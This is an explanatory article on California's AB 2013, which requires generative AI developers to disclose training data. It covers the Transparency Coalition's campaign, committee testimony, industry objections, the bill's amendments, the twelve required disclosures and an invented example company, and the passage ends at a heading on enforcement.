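# The Transparency Coalition's campaign for California's AI training-data disclosure law (AB 2013)

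## The Transparency Coalition, Jacqui Irwin and the case for disclosing training data

Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) is a California law that requires developers of generative AI to post documentation on their websites about the data they used to train it. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or other content resembling its training material. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* gives the text of the law, whose main requirement is a "high-level summary" of the datasets, meaning an overview of them together rather than a description of each one.

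Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat from Thousand Oaks, wrote AB 2013, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 28, 2024. The Transparency Coalition, a Seattle nonprofit only a few months old when Irwin introduced the bill, campaigned for it until it became law. Both founders testified at committee hearings. Four days before the signing, according to the Transparency Coalition (2024), the group joined the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and others in a public letter to Newsom.

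### What training data does to a model

Training data is the material a model learns from. AB 2013 also counts data that a developer uses to test, validate or fine-tune a model. Fine-tuning means training a model further for a narrower purpose. The law defines a developer as anyone who makes or substantially modifies an AI system or service for others to use.

*AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for an April 30, 2024 hearing, explained AI training data to legislators. In a committee analysis, legislative staff explain a bill, list its supporters and opponents, and sometimes propose amendments. Staff wrote that a model processes data during training and adjusts itself to represent that data better, with each piece of data affecting every part of the model. They distinguished predictive AI, which learns from a small, specific dataset,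 as when Netflix suggests a television show, from generative AI such as ChatGPT, which learns from the written contents of the internet. Sorting and labelling data is hard at that scale, and staff warned that a developer who fails to do it can produce a model that gives false or harmful output.

Some training data is synthetic, meaning that a developer generated it to share statistical features of real data. Synthetic data helps where real data is scarce or sensitive, but it can also compound mistakes. Staff quoted a *Scientific American* description of a chain of models, each trained on the output of the one before. When researchers prompted the tenth model to write about historical English architecture, it produced gibberish about jackrabbits.

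Bias, like error, can enter a model through its training data. A model trained on data that covers only some people may work badly for everyone else.

Personal information is hard to remove from a model once it has been used in training. A spreadsheet keeps each entry in a cell, whereas a neural network spreads what it has learned across all its connections. Committee staff concluded that removing data meant retraining the model from scratch, which they estimated would take four to seven months for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship at the time. They were more categorical than the news article they cited, in whose headline researchers called such forgetting "virtually impossible". OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's training time nor its number of connections, so staff took the first from a post on the web forum LessWrong and the second (more than 1.7 trillion) from a news report.

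Copyright owners who cannot find out whether a developer copied their work can neither license it to that developer nor sue over the copying.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), the staff analysis for a June 25 hearing, says that transparency about training data helps people find and reduce bias, deal with hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact) and notice privacy and copyright problems. Disclosure helps with some of these problems more than others. Copyright and privacy questions often depend on whether the training data included certain material, which a summary can show. A summary is much less useful for hallucinations, since a model can learn from accurate text and still make things up.

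### What developers disclosed in early 2024

The first of three examples before legislators concerned GPT-4. In the documentation it published with the model in 2023, OpenAI declined to give details of how it had built the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Senate Judiciary Committee staff took the example from an article by Jack Hardinges and colleagues in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. The article also cites a finding by Schaul and colleagues (2023) that many companies did not document their training data even internally, for fear of finding personal information or copyrighted work in it. If that was right, a disclosure law would make some companies start keeping such records, as well as making existing ones public.

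Both committees also quoted at length from a *New York Times* investigation of April 6, 2024, by Cade Metz and colleagues. Managers, lawyers and engineers at Meta had discussed buying the publisher Simon & Schuster to get long texts. They had also talked about gathering copyrighted material from across the internet, even if lawsuits followed, because licensing would take too long. OpenAI and Google had transcribed YouTube videos to get text for their models, possibly infringing the video makers' copyright. Google had also broadened its terms of service. According to members of its privacy team and an internal message, one motive was to let it use publicly available Google Docs and restaurant reviews on Google Maps for its AI products. Perhaps the best argument for the bill was that the public learned of all this from leaked recordings and unnamed insiders.

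The last and worst example involved LAION-5B, a common dataset for training image generators that its makers had assembled by scraping the web. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told members that in December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory had identified 3,226 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material in the dataset, and that third parties later confirmed much of it. Some images came from large, ordinary sites such as Reddit and Twitter.

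LAION-5B is evidence both for and against AB 2013. Thiel could examine the dataset because its makers had released it openly, whereas no outsider could have examined GPT-4's training data. But a high-level summary would not have exposed the images. At most, the public would have learned from it which products had used LAION-5B, and that information would have become valuable once someone had examined the dataset itself.

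Others were already asking for disclosure. In August 2023 a group of news organisations including the Associated Press and Gannett called on regulators to require transparency about training sets. Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for publishing information about training data, but Congress did not pass it.

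### The Transparency Coalition

In GeekWire's April 2024 podcast episode *Seattle tech leaders launch nonprofit to push for greater transparency in AI*, Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha traced their organisation to a conversation on a camping trip to Whidbey Island, near Seattle. Eleveld is a former US Navy submarine officer who went on to run software and data companies. He led the last of them, the identity-verification firm Ekata, until Mastercard acquired it in 2021. Jaisimha has a doctorate in electrical engineering from the University of Washington, where he is an affiliate professor. He worked at Microsoft, Amazon and RealNetworks before founding Appnique, a startup that applied machine learning to mobile advertising.

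Jaisimha supplied the technical argument. He told GeekWire that he had long liked AI for constrained problems with carefully chosen data, but had grown worried about "the sloppy nature of data collection practices". In a university profile, *A call for AI data transparency* (Gillam, 2024), he said that models hallucinate because they take in huge amounts of uncurated material, and that a model with a transparent, curated dataset hallucinates less and often works more efficiently. Gillam reported this as fact, but supported it with Jaisimha's experience rather than a measured comparison.

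Eleveld argued on economic grounds that if developers had to license their data, the licences would become "part of your cost of goods", and projects would narrow to specific tasks, such as detecting pancreatic cancer, instead of trying to answer every question. He thought this would benefit society. That aim goes well beyond informing consumers and helps to explain the coalition's wider programme. The founders wanted legislation to require audits of training data and to let developers use personal or copyrighted material only if its owner had opted in. AB 2013 adopted their call for disclosure but neither of these measures. In *AI Transparency For the Greater Good*, the Transparency Coalition compares disclosure to printing the ingredients on a can of soup. It also asks lawmakers to require labels on AI-generated content and to limit how much personal data companies collect.

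The founders chose to work in state capitals. Jaisimha told Gillam that states can often act faster than the federal government, and that many leading AI companies have their headquarters in Washington state or California. The coalition claimed an early success in March 2024, when Washington state created an AI task force whose remit included the regulation of training data.

Sources differ slightly on when the coalition was founded. Gillam dated the founding to October 2023, while the coalition's lobbying arm gave September in a tax return that Civic Intelligence's *Transparency Coalition Action Fund* reproduces. The coalition is legally two organisations. The older one, the Transparency Coalition Action Fund, is a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit with wide freedom to lobby but whose donors get no tax deduction. In April 2024 the founders added a 501(c)(3) charity, Transparency Coalition AI, for research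 and public education; it reported no lobbying that year. "Transparency Coalition" refers to both here, as it generally does in the coalition's own writing.

Most of the coalition's donors are undisclosed, although the amounts it raised are public. Eleveld told GeekWire that he and his wife were providing the seed funding. The Action Fund received $250,000 in contributions in 2023 and $200,000 in 2024. The charity received another $435,000 in 2024, according to its return on Civic Intelligence. Public copies of the returns omit contributors' names, so it is unknown how much of the $885,000 total came from the Elevelds. *Transparency Coalition Ai*, a page on the funding database Grantable, lists one outside grant of $32,500, from the Hug Morenz Foundation for Media Literacy. That grant dates from 2025, after Newsom had signed the bill.

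The operation was small for a lobbying campaign. The Action Fund spent $259,902 in 2024, according to its tax return on Civic Intelligence, and that covered its work in Washington and on other California bills as well as AB 2013. It had no employees. The two organisations together paid Jaisimha $120,000 and Eleveld nothing.

### Jacqui Irwin and consumer confidence

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin was an unusual opponent for the technology industry. She has a degree in systems engineering and helped troubleshoot launches of the Navy's Trident II missiles at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. She later worked at the aerospace company Teledyne. Her *Biography* lists her as chair of the Assembly's select committee on cybersecurity and co-chair of a national task force of state legislators on AI, privacy and cybersecurity. She also sat on the privacy committee that first heard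 AB 2013.

A spring 2024 CalMatters profile, republished by KQED as *The Legislature's Top Expert on Tech is Taking on the Industry*, described Irwin's ties to the industry. TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, named her legislator of the year in 2017. Two years later she wrote a bill that critics said would have weakened California's consumer privacy law. Her husband was then chief operating officer of Amazon's subsidiary Ring, but she denied any conflict of interest. Technology companies had given her campaigns at least $288,000. Yet her votes since 2015 had matched TechNet's position on only 28% of bills, and TechNet opposed AB 2013. Her history made it hard to dismiss the bill as the work of someone who disliked or misunderstood the industry. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that has sometimes opposed Irwin's bills, told CalMatters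 that their disagreements rarely arose because Irwin misunderstood the technology.

Irwin says her interest began at a meeting of the National Conference of State Legislatures, where a doctors' group discussed using AI in dispensing medication. Nobody could tell whether such systems were biased, because the companies did not have to disclose their training data. She thought of a drug trial that had tested a medicine only on white suburban men. Medication dispensing is a good example of the problem, but AB 2013 as enacted may not cover it, because the law applies only to generative AI and a tool that recommends doses may well be predictive.

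Irwin's formal case, which both committees printed, rested on consumer confidence. She argued that companies were adopting AI faster than the public was coming to trust it, and that people had "valid questions" about how developers made these systems and whether they improved on what they replaced. In her view, confidence had to start with the choice of training data, the foundation of an AI system. Documentation would let a consumer decide whether to trust a product, compare it with a rival, or take precautions against its weaknesses. This reasoning suits a hospital or a business choosing software better than someone opening a chatbot, since an institution is more likely to have staff who can interpret a description of datasets. Irwin wanted people to have grounds for trusting AI products, while Eleveld hoped that transparency would make the products narrower, but both could support the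 same disclosure.

### An author-sponsored bill

In the California legislature, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside organisation that proposes it and helps to get it passed. AB 2013 had no outside sponsor, and both the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and the Senate Judiciary Committee called it "author-sponsored", meaning that Irwin put it forward herself. Both committees listed the coalition among the bill's supporters, as one of five in April and one of nine in June. The coalition itself has repeatedly named Irwin as the sponsor and credits her with crafting the law.

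The coalition claims some influence on the bill's text. Its *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom's desk* reported that the coalition's founders had worked closely with the people behind the bill and proposed ways to strengthen and clarify its aims. The Action Fund also told the tax authorities that it had begun making contacts in the California legislature in 2023, before Irwin introduced the bill on January 31, 2024. Neither statement identifies a provision that came from the coalition, and Irwin's own account of the bill's origin starts with the doctors. The committee analyses establish only that the coalition supported the bill and that its founders gave evidence.

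A California bill begins in the house of the member who introduces it. One or more policy committees hear witnesses, can amend the text, and vote. The full house then votes, and the bill goes through committees and a floor vote in the other house. If the second house has changed the text, the first must agree to the changes. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. AB 2013 took just under eight months to complete this process, according to the dates in LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB2013* (2024). The coalition and the industry argued their cases in public at the committee hearings in each house.

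## The coalition's testimony, its allies and the industry's objections

On April 30, 2024, Jacqui Irwin introduced Rob Eleveld of the Transparency Coalition to the Assembly's privacy committee as her primary witness for AB 2013. He had two minutes to testify. When Joe Patterson, who was chairing, asked for other witnesses in support, nobody came forward.

### The founders before the committees

Eleveld based his testimony, which CalMatters has transcribed, on a definition of transparency as "a property of a system to imply openness and accountability". He took it from a glossary of trustworthy AI that he attributed to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. He said the largest developers of generative AI were showing neither openness nor accountability and were "setting the benchmark for everyone else".

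He singled out a few of the bill's dozen or so items. He wanted the public to know when a developer had collected its data, when it had first and last used a dataset in training, and whether it had bought the data, licensed it or found it in the public domain. He said the most important question for Californians was perhaps whether private information had gone into the model. He did not mention copyright by name, although the bill had an item on it. He called the requirements "not heavy-handed" and said they would not hold back innovation by small businesses.

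Eleveld also wanted the legislature to act quickly. In the Transparency Coalition's published version of his remarks, he warned against repeating the "missteps and inaction" of social media's early years. This warning supports legislating early more than it supports disclosure in particular, since he did not say which early law would have prevented the harms of social media, or whether a law like AB 2013 would have helped.

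Patterson asked Eleveld whether it concerned him that California might have such a law when the other 49 states and other countries did not. Eleveld, who had managed small businesses for most of his career, said it did not. He did not think the law would stop the technology industry from innovating, and he added that people would need transparency before they trusted AI. His answer dealt with the burden of one law, but companies may worry more about satisfying many. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) complained of unnecessary burdens on businesses that already operate under several regulatory regimes. AB 2013 is a mild case of that problem because anyone can read a summary once a developer has posted it for Californians. A second state's law would add almost no work unless it required a different summary.

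The members present voted 5–0 for the bill and left the vote open for absent colleagues. The Transparency Coalition reported a final count of 8–1.

Jai Jaisimha testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on the evening of June 25. According to the CalMatters transcript, he repeated Eleveld's definition and the charge against the largest developers. Unlike Eleveld, he said the most important item was where the data came from and under what licences developers had obtained it, whether it was copyrighted, personal or aggregated from consumers. Either emphasis suited the founders, who wanted developers to get permission for both personal and copyrighted material.

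He then said that citizens knew more about what went into a pack of gum than about what went into AI models. The Transparency Coalition used the line as a photo caption in *California's Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor*.

Todd O'Boyle spoke for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association whose partners include Google and the image-generator company Midjourney, though he said partners had no vote or veto over its positions. He responded with his own food analogy, comparing the bill to making a chef post her recipes online each time she developed a new dish. He preferred something like a nutrition label, on which a developer might give rounded percentages for, say, the languages of its source material.

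The bill was closer to Jaisimha's comparison than to O'Boyle's. A recipe gives amounts and steps, while an ingredient list mostly gives names. The June text asked for the sources or owners of the datasets and let developers state the number of data points in general ranges. O'Boyle's label would have given proportions without sources. A reader might learn that a tenth of the text was in Spanish, but not who had written it. That could help a Spanish speaker choose a chatbot, but it wouldn't help a novelist who suspected that a developer had copied her books.

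No senator asked either man a question. The committee voted 6–0 that evening, and the Transparency Coalition reported a final count of 10–1 after absent members' votes were added.

### Is the choice of data a trade secret?

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A law that made developers publish such information would end its status as a trade secret.

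Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that AB 2013 risked doing this. The Chamber opposed the bill unless Irwin made stated changes. Daylami said that the "actual selection of data and datasets" for a particular model was proprietary, as were the expertise and judgment behind it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a letter the Chamber wrote for a group of industry associations, which said that this selection "is part of what differentiates providers".

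Suppose two developers can both copy the public web, and one has learned from many expensive training runs that more textbooks and fewer forum posts make a better model. If the other could see the first developer's data mixture, it would get the benefit without paying for the runs.

Committee staff accepted part of this argument. They thought each item on the bill's list might be harmless alone, but that a competitor who combined them might be able to infer exactly what data a developer had used. To prevent this, they proposed the high-level summary, and Irwin accepted their amendment before Eleveld began to speak. Daylami said the amendment would "go a long way" towards resolving the problem. In June she spoke about the bill's breadth, its effect on older systems and the work of complying, and left trade secrets to O'Boyle, who told senators that the bill would still force developers to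 reveal "essential business intelligence" to competitors.

Eleveld had asked to speak again in April, after Patterson said that trade secrets worried him. Eleveld said that at the company he used to run, most of the secrets were in how it selected and organised its data, whereas the bill required only an outline of the types of data. He knew the business, but his company had used data to produce machine-learning scores, and the secrets of a model such as GPT-4 may lie elsewhere. A bigger difficulty was that the bill's text, in both April and June, required developers to describe how they had cleaned, processed or modified their datasets, and for what purpose. If Eleveld was right about where the secrets were, developers had most reason to fear this requirement.

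Jaisimha went further and called the trade-secret objection "a false narrative". He told senators that developers largely used the same data and that their models differed because of the ingenuity of their training methods. The bill did not require developers to disclose those proprietary methods. If he was right, a summary of the common material would give nothing away. But outsiders could hardly check his claim, because developers were not disclosing their data, which was the coalition's complaint. The claim is also hard to reconcile with other arguments for the bill. Irwin wanted consumers to compare rival products by their training data, which would be of little use if the data was nearly the same. Jaisimha himself had argued that a model with a curated dataset hallucinates less and often works more efficiently. If so, a well-chosen dataset is worth money, and the Chamber was right that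 some of a model's value lies in its data.

Both founders also cited licensing deals. Eleveld told the Assembly committee that the *Financial Times* had just announced an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had already announced licences from the Associated Press and the publisher Axel Springer, and the image library Shutterstock had announced deals with Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple. Two months later Jaisimha asked senators why the industry insisted on "loudly announcing every single licensing deal" if training data was such a secret.

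Jaisimha could not have known that the industry announced every deal. Eleveld had said more carefully that companies announced theirs "selectively", but that makes the argument weaker. A developer that publicises some of its licences may have others it keeps quiet about, as well as material it scraped from the web, and it need not say how much of each it uses. By Eleveld's own account, the *Financial Times* and Shutterstock had made some of the announcements, and a seller may want publicity that its customer does not. The deals do show that a developer can sometimes name a source, as the bill required, without harm. They are good evidence against treating all training data as secret, but not against the Chamber's narrower point about how a developer selects and combines it.

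The opponents offered no better evidence at the hearings. Neither Daylami nor O'Boyle named a company that had lost business because of a similar disclosure, and the founders did not name one that had published such a summary without being harmed.

### Who would use the disclosures?

In the letter that the Assembly committee quoted, the Chamber also questioned whether knowing a model's training data would help anyone judge how well it performs in a particular use. A model can learn from suitable data and still perform badly.

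This is a fair objection to the idea that consumers could choose products by their training data. An employer considering a program that screens job applications would learn more by running it on past applications than by reading about its datasets. The employer might still use the dataset information to decide what to test. For example, if the developer trained the program on applicants from one industry, the employer could look for errors with applicants from another. But performance was not the only reason for the bill. An illustrator may want to know whether a developer used her drawings, regardless of how well the model draws.

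The Chamber argued that a company's choice of training data is valuable enough to protect, and also that knowing it would tell people little about the product. Both claims can be true, because an engineer at a rival company can use details that mean nothing to a customer. In that case, the law would inform competitors but not the public.

Oakland Privacy, a citizens' group that supported the bill, had a similar worry. It told the Assembly committee that the hard part would be the format of the disclosures, which depended on who was supposed to read them. Highly technical documents would suit engineers and scientists and could provide some checks and balances, the group said. But if Irwin wanted reasonably tech-savvy members of the public to act on the information, it expected that the bill would have to prescribe a format. Otherwise developers might publish documents that were "virtually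 useless to anyone but a highly trained engineer".

The industry group SIIA wanted the bill to cover only high-risk systems, and wrote that targeted transparency measures were necessary to prevent "consumer fatigue". Consumers might well read each disclosure more carefully if there were fewer of them, but the disclosures would be no easier to understand, which was Oakland Privacy's concern.

Irwin responded in June by telling the Senate committee that she hoped to close the gap in understanding between consumers and developers with the information in the disclosures and "likely some assistance from civil society groups". Relying on such groups is more realistic than expecting people to study a developer's documentation before they use a chatbot. It also has support in a framework by Kasia Chmielinski and colleagues, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted to its members. They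 wrote that documentation helps with advocacy and with writing and enforcing regulations, as well as with consumer choice. On that view, a summary can be worth publishing even if only a few hundred people read it, provided that they include journalists, lawyers and researchers who can explain it. Those readers would still need enough detail to work with, and the amendment that protected trade secrets had reduced the detail.

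### The bill's allies and opponents

AB 2013 gained four registered supporters and two opponents between April and June, according to lists published by the Assembly committee and the Senate Judiciary Committee.

| | Registered in April | Added by June |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | Concept Art Association; Oakland Privacy; Santa Monica Democratic Club; Secure Justice; Transparency Coalition | California Democratic Party; California Labor Federation; Los Angeles County Democratic Party; Perk Advocacy |
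| Opponents | Chamber of Progress; TechNet; Software & Information Industry Association; California Chamber of Commerce; Insights Association; California Bankers Association; California Land Title Association; Personal Insurance Federation of California; National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies | American Property Casualty Insurance Association; Computer & Communications Industry Association |

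In April only Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the other eight groups asked for amendments. Five of the eleven opponents in June represented insurers, banks or land title companies. They probably objected because the bill then covered all AI. The industry associations complained to the Senate committee that the bill's definition of AI arguably covered even the most rudimentary prediction models, and insurers and banks routinely use prediction models.

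Supporters wanted disclosure for different reasons. Concept Art Association represents artists who design characters and settings for films and games. It told the Assembly committee that developers acquired data in a way that was "unscrupulous, opaque and predatory", and it called the bill a first step toward protection.

Oakland Privacy focused on personal information, citing Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that had scraped social media for a database of almost 20 billion images. Anyone could see the pictures, but the platforms' rules forbade large-scale scraping for profit. The group wanted disclosure to expose companies like this and to inform lawmakers who were still deciding what developers could use. It acknowledged that data sources were only one part of transparency. In many of the transparency models then being designed, it was also crucial that people could explain an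 AI system's output and audit the system. Secure Justice, another early supporter, called the bill pragmatic and said it did not place an undue burden on developers.

The California Labor Federation was the most important supporter to join in June, and its representative, Elmer Lizardi, also registered support at the Senate hearing. The federation was concerned about AI that helps employers decide whom to hire or evaluates current employees. "Workers and the public cannot be left in the dark", it wrote. The June bill covered such tools, but the law Newsom signed covers only generative AI and may not apply to many of them. The committees printed no reasons from Perk Advocacy or the three Democratic Party organisations.

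No source credits the Transparency Coalition with recruiting any of these groups, but two of them used the same wording. In April, Oakland Privacy described the disclosures as information that "the public is entitled to" to understand a system's "potential efficacy" and what its output was "predicated upon". The federation's June letter used the same three phrases in the same order, which suggests that one group had seen the other's letter or that both had worked from a common text.

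More organisations joined in September, when the bill was on Newsom's desk. NAVA (2024), the National Association of Voice Actors, wrote to him on September 19 with a fellow of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. They asked him to sign both AB 2013 and SB 1047, a more contentious bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, which he later vetoed. They wrote that Americans' trust in AI had fallen from 50% to 35%, a loss of confidence that Irwin had also described, but gave no source for the figures. They also told Newsom that both bills were the product of negotiation and compromise, and mentioned an advertisement that had used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice.

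Five days later, the Transparency Coalition signed a letter with the Authors Guild, SAG-AFTRA, the National Music Publishers Association, IGGY Ventures and the Dataset Providers Alliance. None of the other five had been on the June list. Writers and music publishers, as copyright owners, had an interest in learning who had copied their work. The actors in SAG-AFTRA had a similar interest in recordings of their performances, and the union later co-sponsored AB 412, another California bill, on developers' use of copyrighted material (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

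The Dataset Providers Alliance had a commercial interest, because its members license data to AI developers. A developer that must disclose whether it licensed its data has one more reason to license some. The coalition did not explain what interest IGGY Ventures had.

Most of these signatories shared an interest in copyright, but the passages that the Transparency Coalition quoted from the letter do not mention it. In those passages, the signatories praise the bill for balancing innovation with privacy, giving developers clear guidance and exempting systems that serve national security and defence. These points may have been a better way than copyright to approach a governor whose state is home to many of the developers. The coalition wrote that it had "joined" the other signatories, but did not say who had organised the letter.

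## How the bill changed in 2024 and what the final law requires

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) was short when Jacqui Irwin introduced it on January 31. It would have required developers to disclose each dataset's source or owner, the categories of data in it, when the data was collected, when the dataset was first and last used, and whether they had bought it, licensed it or found it in the public domain. They would also have had to disclose any use of synthetic data generation.

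Plural Policy's *AB 2013* (2024) lists six later versions of the bill, but only the first four changed the text. The last two repeat the August 19 version, which became law.

| Version | Main changes | Who had asked for them |
|---|---|---|
| April 22 | Eleven items for each dataset; a wide definition of training; an exemption for security systems | Irwin made the amendments; no outside request on record |
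| May 2 | A high-level summary of the datasets; a new definition of AI | Committee staff proposed both |
| June 17 | Dataset sizes in general ranges; a lighter rule for older systems; exemptions for aircraft and national defence | Irwin made the amendments; industry had asked for relief for older systems |
| August 19 | Generative AI only; nothing released before 2022; less detail about the data | Industry had asked for a narrower bill, but not for a limit to generative AI |

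### From each dataset to a high-level summary

Irwin made the bill much more demanding on April 22, eight days before its first hearing. Developers would have to give each dataset's size, explain how it served the system's purpose, describe any cleaning, and disclose whether it contained copyrighted material or personal information. They would also have to define every category of data and provide sample values. If they had merged datasets, they would have to make the same disclosures for the originals. The January text had set a single deadline for documentation, but the new text required fresh documentation before each release.

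Staff then proposed the amendment that Irwin accepted at the hearing. It replaced "a description of each dataset" with "a high-level summary of the datasets" and made the rest of the list plural. A developer would have had to answer the question about personal information separately for each dataset under the old wording, but one answer can now cover them all. The plural makes it harder for competitors to work out a developer's exact data, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection intended, but it also means the public can no longer match the details to particular datasets.

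Other parts of the May 2 text were still detailed, requiring sample values, a description of all data cleaning, and separate disclosures for merged datasets. Irwin dropped the rule on merged datasets in June. The August amendments removed the sample values and required developers to disclose only whether they had cleaned the data and for what purpose. If Rob Eleveld was right that most trade secrets are in how data is processed, the August change protected developers more than the high-level summary did.

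One June edit may have helped copyright owners. The April text required developers to say whether a dataset included protected data "requiring the purchase or licensure of the data". A developer who believed that copyright law let it train on books without permission could have answered no. Irwin deleted those words, so developers must now disclose whether a dataset includes any protected material, whatever they think of their right to use it. They can also do so without conceding that they needed a licence. The committee analyses contain no published request for the edit.

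The staff's other amendment replaced the definition of AI with one from other bills the committee had passed. The old definition covered systems that "generate content and make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by humans. The new one covers any machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. The change made California's bills more consistent without clearly narrowing AB 2013. In June the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted industry associations that wanted the definition to mention varying levels of autonomy. The May text already did, so they seem to have been objecting to the older wording.

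### How far the industry's requests succeeded

In its April letter on behalf of the industry associations, the California Chamber of Commerce mainly asked for the bill to cover only high-risk AI, define training and developers more narrowly, exempt existing systems, and rule out private lawsuits.

The associations explained that a system was not high-risk if, for example, it performed only a "narrow procedural task". Irwin never limited the bill to high-risk systems, and the August amendments instead restricted it to generative AI. A high-risk bill would probably have covered a program that ranks job applicants but not a chatbot that writes poems. AB 2013 covers the chatbot and may well not cover the ranking program.

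The narrower scope was probably better for insurers and banks, which use prediction models, than what they had asked for. CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024) reproduces lists of eleven opponents before the August amendments and three afterwards. The Chamber of Commerce and all the insurance, banking and land title groups had dropped off, while Chamber of Progress, TechNet and SIIA remained. The lists do not include reasons, but the timing suggests that the narrower scope satisfied most of the groups that dropped off. It also suited the Transparency Coalition's founders in one respect, since their testimony had criticised the developers of generative AI in particular.

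The industry got less of what it wanted on definitions. SIIA had complained that "training" and "developer" were unclear. Committee staff thought the definition of a developer was "broad, but not vague". They were more sympathetic about training, and suggested defining it as exposing AI to data to alter the relationship between inputs and outputs, and dealing with testing data elsewhere. But Irwin kept testing, validating and fine-tuning in the definition.

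Irwin narrowed the definition of developer. In June, the bill was amended to exclude systems that a company makes for its affiliates or for a hospital's medical staff, and in August it was limited to systems made for members of the public. A doctors' group had first interested Irwin in the subject, but the final law does not cover a generative tool built only for a hospital's doctors. The committee analyses do not explain this exclusion.

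The law is unclear about who must disclose training data when one company fine-tunes another's model. Assembly staff told members in August that only the original developer would have to disclose its data. Yet the enacted definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system, and fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification. The staff's account and the definition can be partly reconciled, because the law requires a description of data used "by the developer". On that reading, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model and offers it to the public must describe its own data, which the original developer need not describe.

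The bill's treatment of older systems changed twice. Staff had seen no reason for a consumer-protection law to exempt products that Californians were already using. But they conceded that developers might have no record of when they first and last used a particular dataset, and suggested a narrow exemption for those dates. Irwin's June text went further, letting developers of any system available before 2025 rely on information "reasonably available" to them or, if they found none, describe how they had searched.

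In August a cutoff date replaced this allowance. The law exempts systems released before January 1, 2022, unless the developer has substantially modified them since, but treats all later systems alike. The change helped a company with an image generator from 2021, but one with a 2023 chatbot and poor records could no longer rely on the allowance. By then the bill at least no longer required developers to disclose the date of last use.

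The final law did not address two complaints about the bill. It still includes the words "but not be limited to", which Chamber of Progress had said left developers unsure what else they had to publish. It also does not bar private lawsuits.

### The twelve disclosures

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers to post at least the following on their own websites:

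1. The sources or owners of the datasets.
2. How the datasets further the intended purpose of the system.
3. The number of data points, which may be in general ranges, with estimates for datasets that keep changing.
4. The types of data points, meaning the types of labels in labelled data and the general characteristics of unlabelled data.
5. Whether the datasets include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain.
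6. Whether the developer purchased or licensed the datasets.
7. Whether the datasets include personal information.
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers without identifying individuals.
9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose.
10. The period of data collection, with a notice if collection is continuing.
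11. The dates on which the developer first used the datasets.
12. Whether the developer used, or continuously uses, synthetic data generation. It may explain why, but need not.

The law does not define "dataset" or "data point". The law firm Goodwin (2025) reads "data" broadly, as any item used in training, because the law treats data as something copyright can protect. US copyright protects creative expression rather than individual facts. Even on this reading, a developer must decide whether a thousand-word newspaper article counts as one data point or a thousand.

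Developers had to post their documentation by January 1, 2026, and must do so before each later release of a new or substantially modified system. A substantial modification is a new version or other update that "materially changes" what a system does or how well it performs. Retraining and fine-tuning count if they have that effect. The requirement applies to both free and paid products.

The law has three exemptions. The first covers systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, which includes detecting security breaches, resisting fraud and protecting people's physical safety. The second covers systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in US airspace. The third covers systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes and supplied only to a federal entity. The committee analyses do not identify who asked for any of these exemptions.

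### An invented example

Suppose a fictional company, Fernleaf, releases a chatbot in March 2026. Fernleaf trained it on two billion web pages it had crawled, four million articles it had licensed from a newspaper group, and ten million question-and-answer pairs that an older model had generated from those articles. The April 22 version of the bill and the final law would have required different documentation for this chatbot.

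| | April 22 text | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A separate description of the crawl, the archive and the generated pairs | One summary of all three |
| Size | A figure for each dataset | "One to five billion items" |
| Contents | Every category of data in each dataset, with its format and sample values | "Web pages, news articles and question-and-answer text" |
| Copyright | An answer for each dataset | "Yes" |
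| Licensing | No for the crawl, yes for the archive | "Some of the data is licensed" |
| Personal information | An answer for each dataset | "Yes" |
| Cleaning | A description of what Fernleaf did to each dataset | "Yes, to remove duplicates and abusive pages" |
| Dates | Collection period, first use and last use for each dataset | Collection period and first use |
| Synthetic data | Yes, with a full description of the generated pairs | "Yes" |

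Fernleaf would also have to name the sources or owners of its data and give the datasets' purpose under either text.

A rival newspaper would have learned more from the April version, where it could have seen that the crawl contained copyrighted work Fernleaf had not licensed. From the final version, it learns only that the data includes copyrighted work and that some of the data is licensed. Both statements are true, but a reader might wrongly conclude from them that Fernleaf paid for everything it needed to.

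Even under the April text, the newspaper might not have learned whether its own site was in the crawl. The text required "the source or owner of the dataset", and Fernleaf could have named itself as the owner or given "the public web" as the source. The final law also leaves room for a vague answer, because it calls for a high-level summary and does not state how precisely a developer must identify a source.

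If Fernleaf retrained the chatbot in June 2026 and made it much better at arithmetic, it would have to post documentation for the new version before releasing it, but it would not have to do so if it only changed the colour of a button.

Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* (2024), written before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, warned of "unique challenges for customers in interpreting the information". Fernleaf's customers, for example, would not be able to tell from the summary how much of the chatbot's behaviour came from the licensed news and how much from the crawl.

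### Who can enforce the law?

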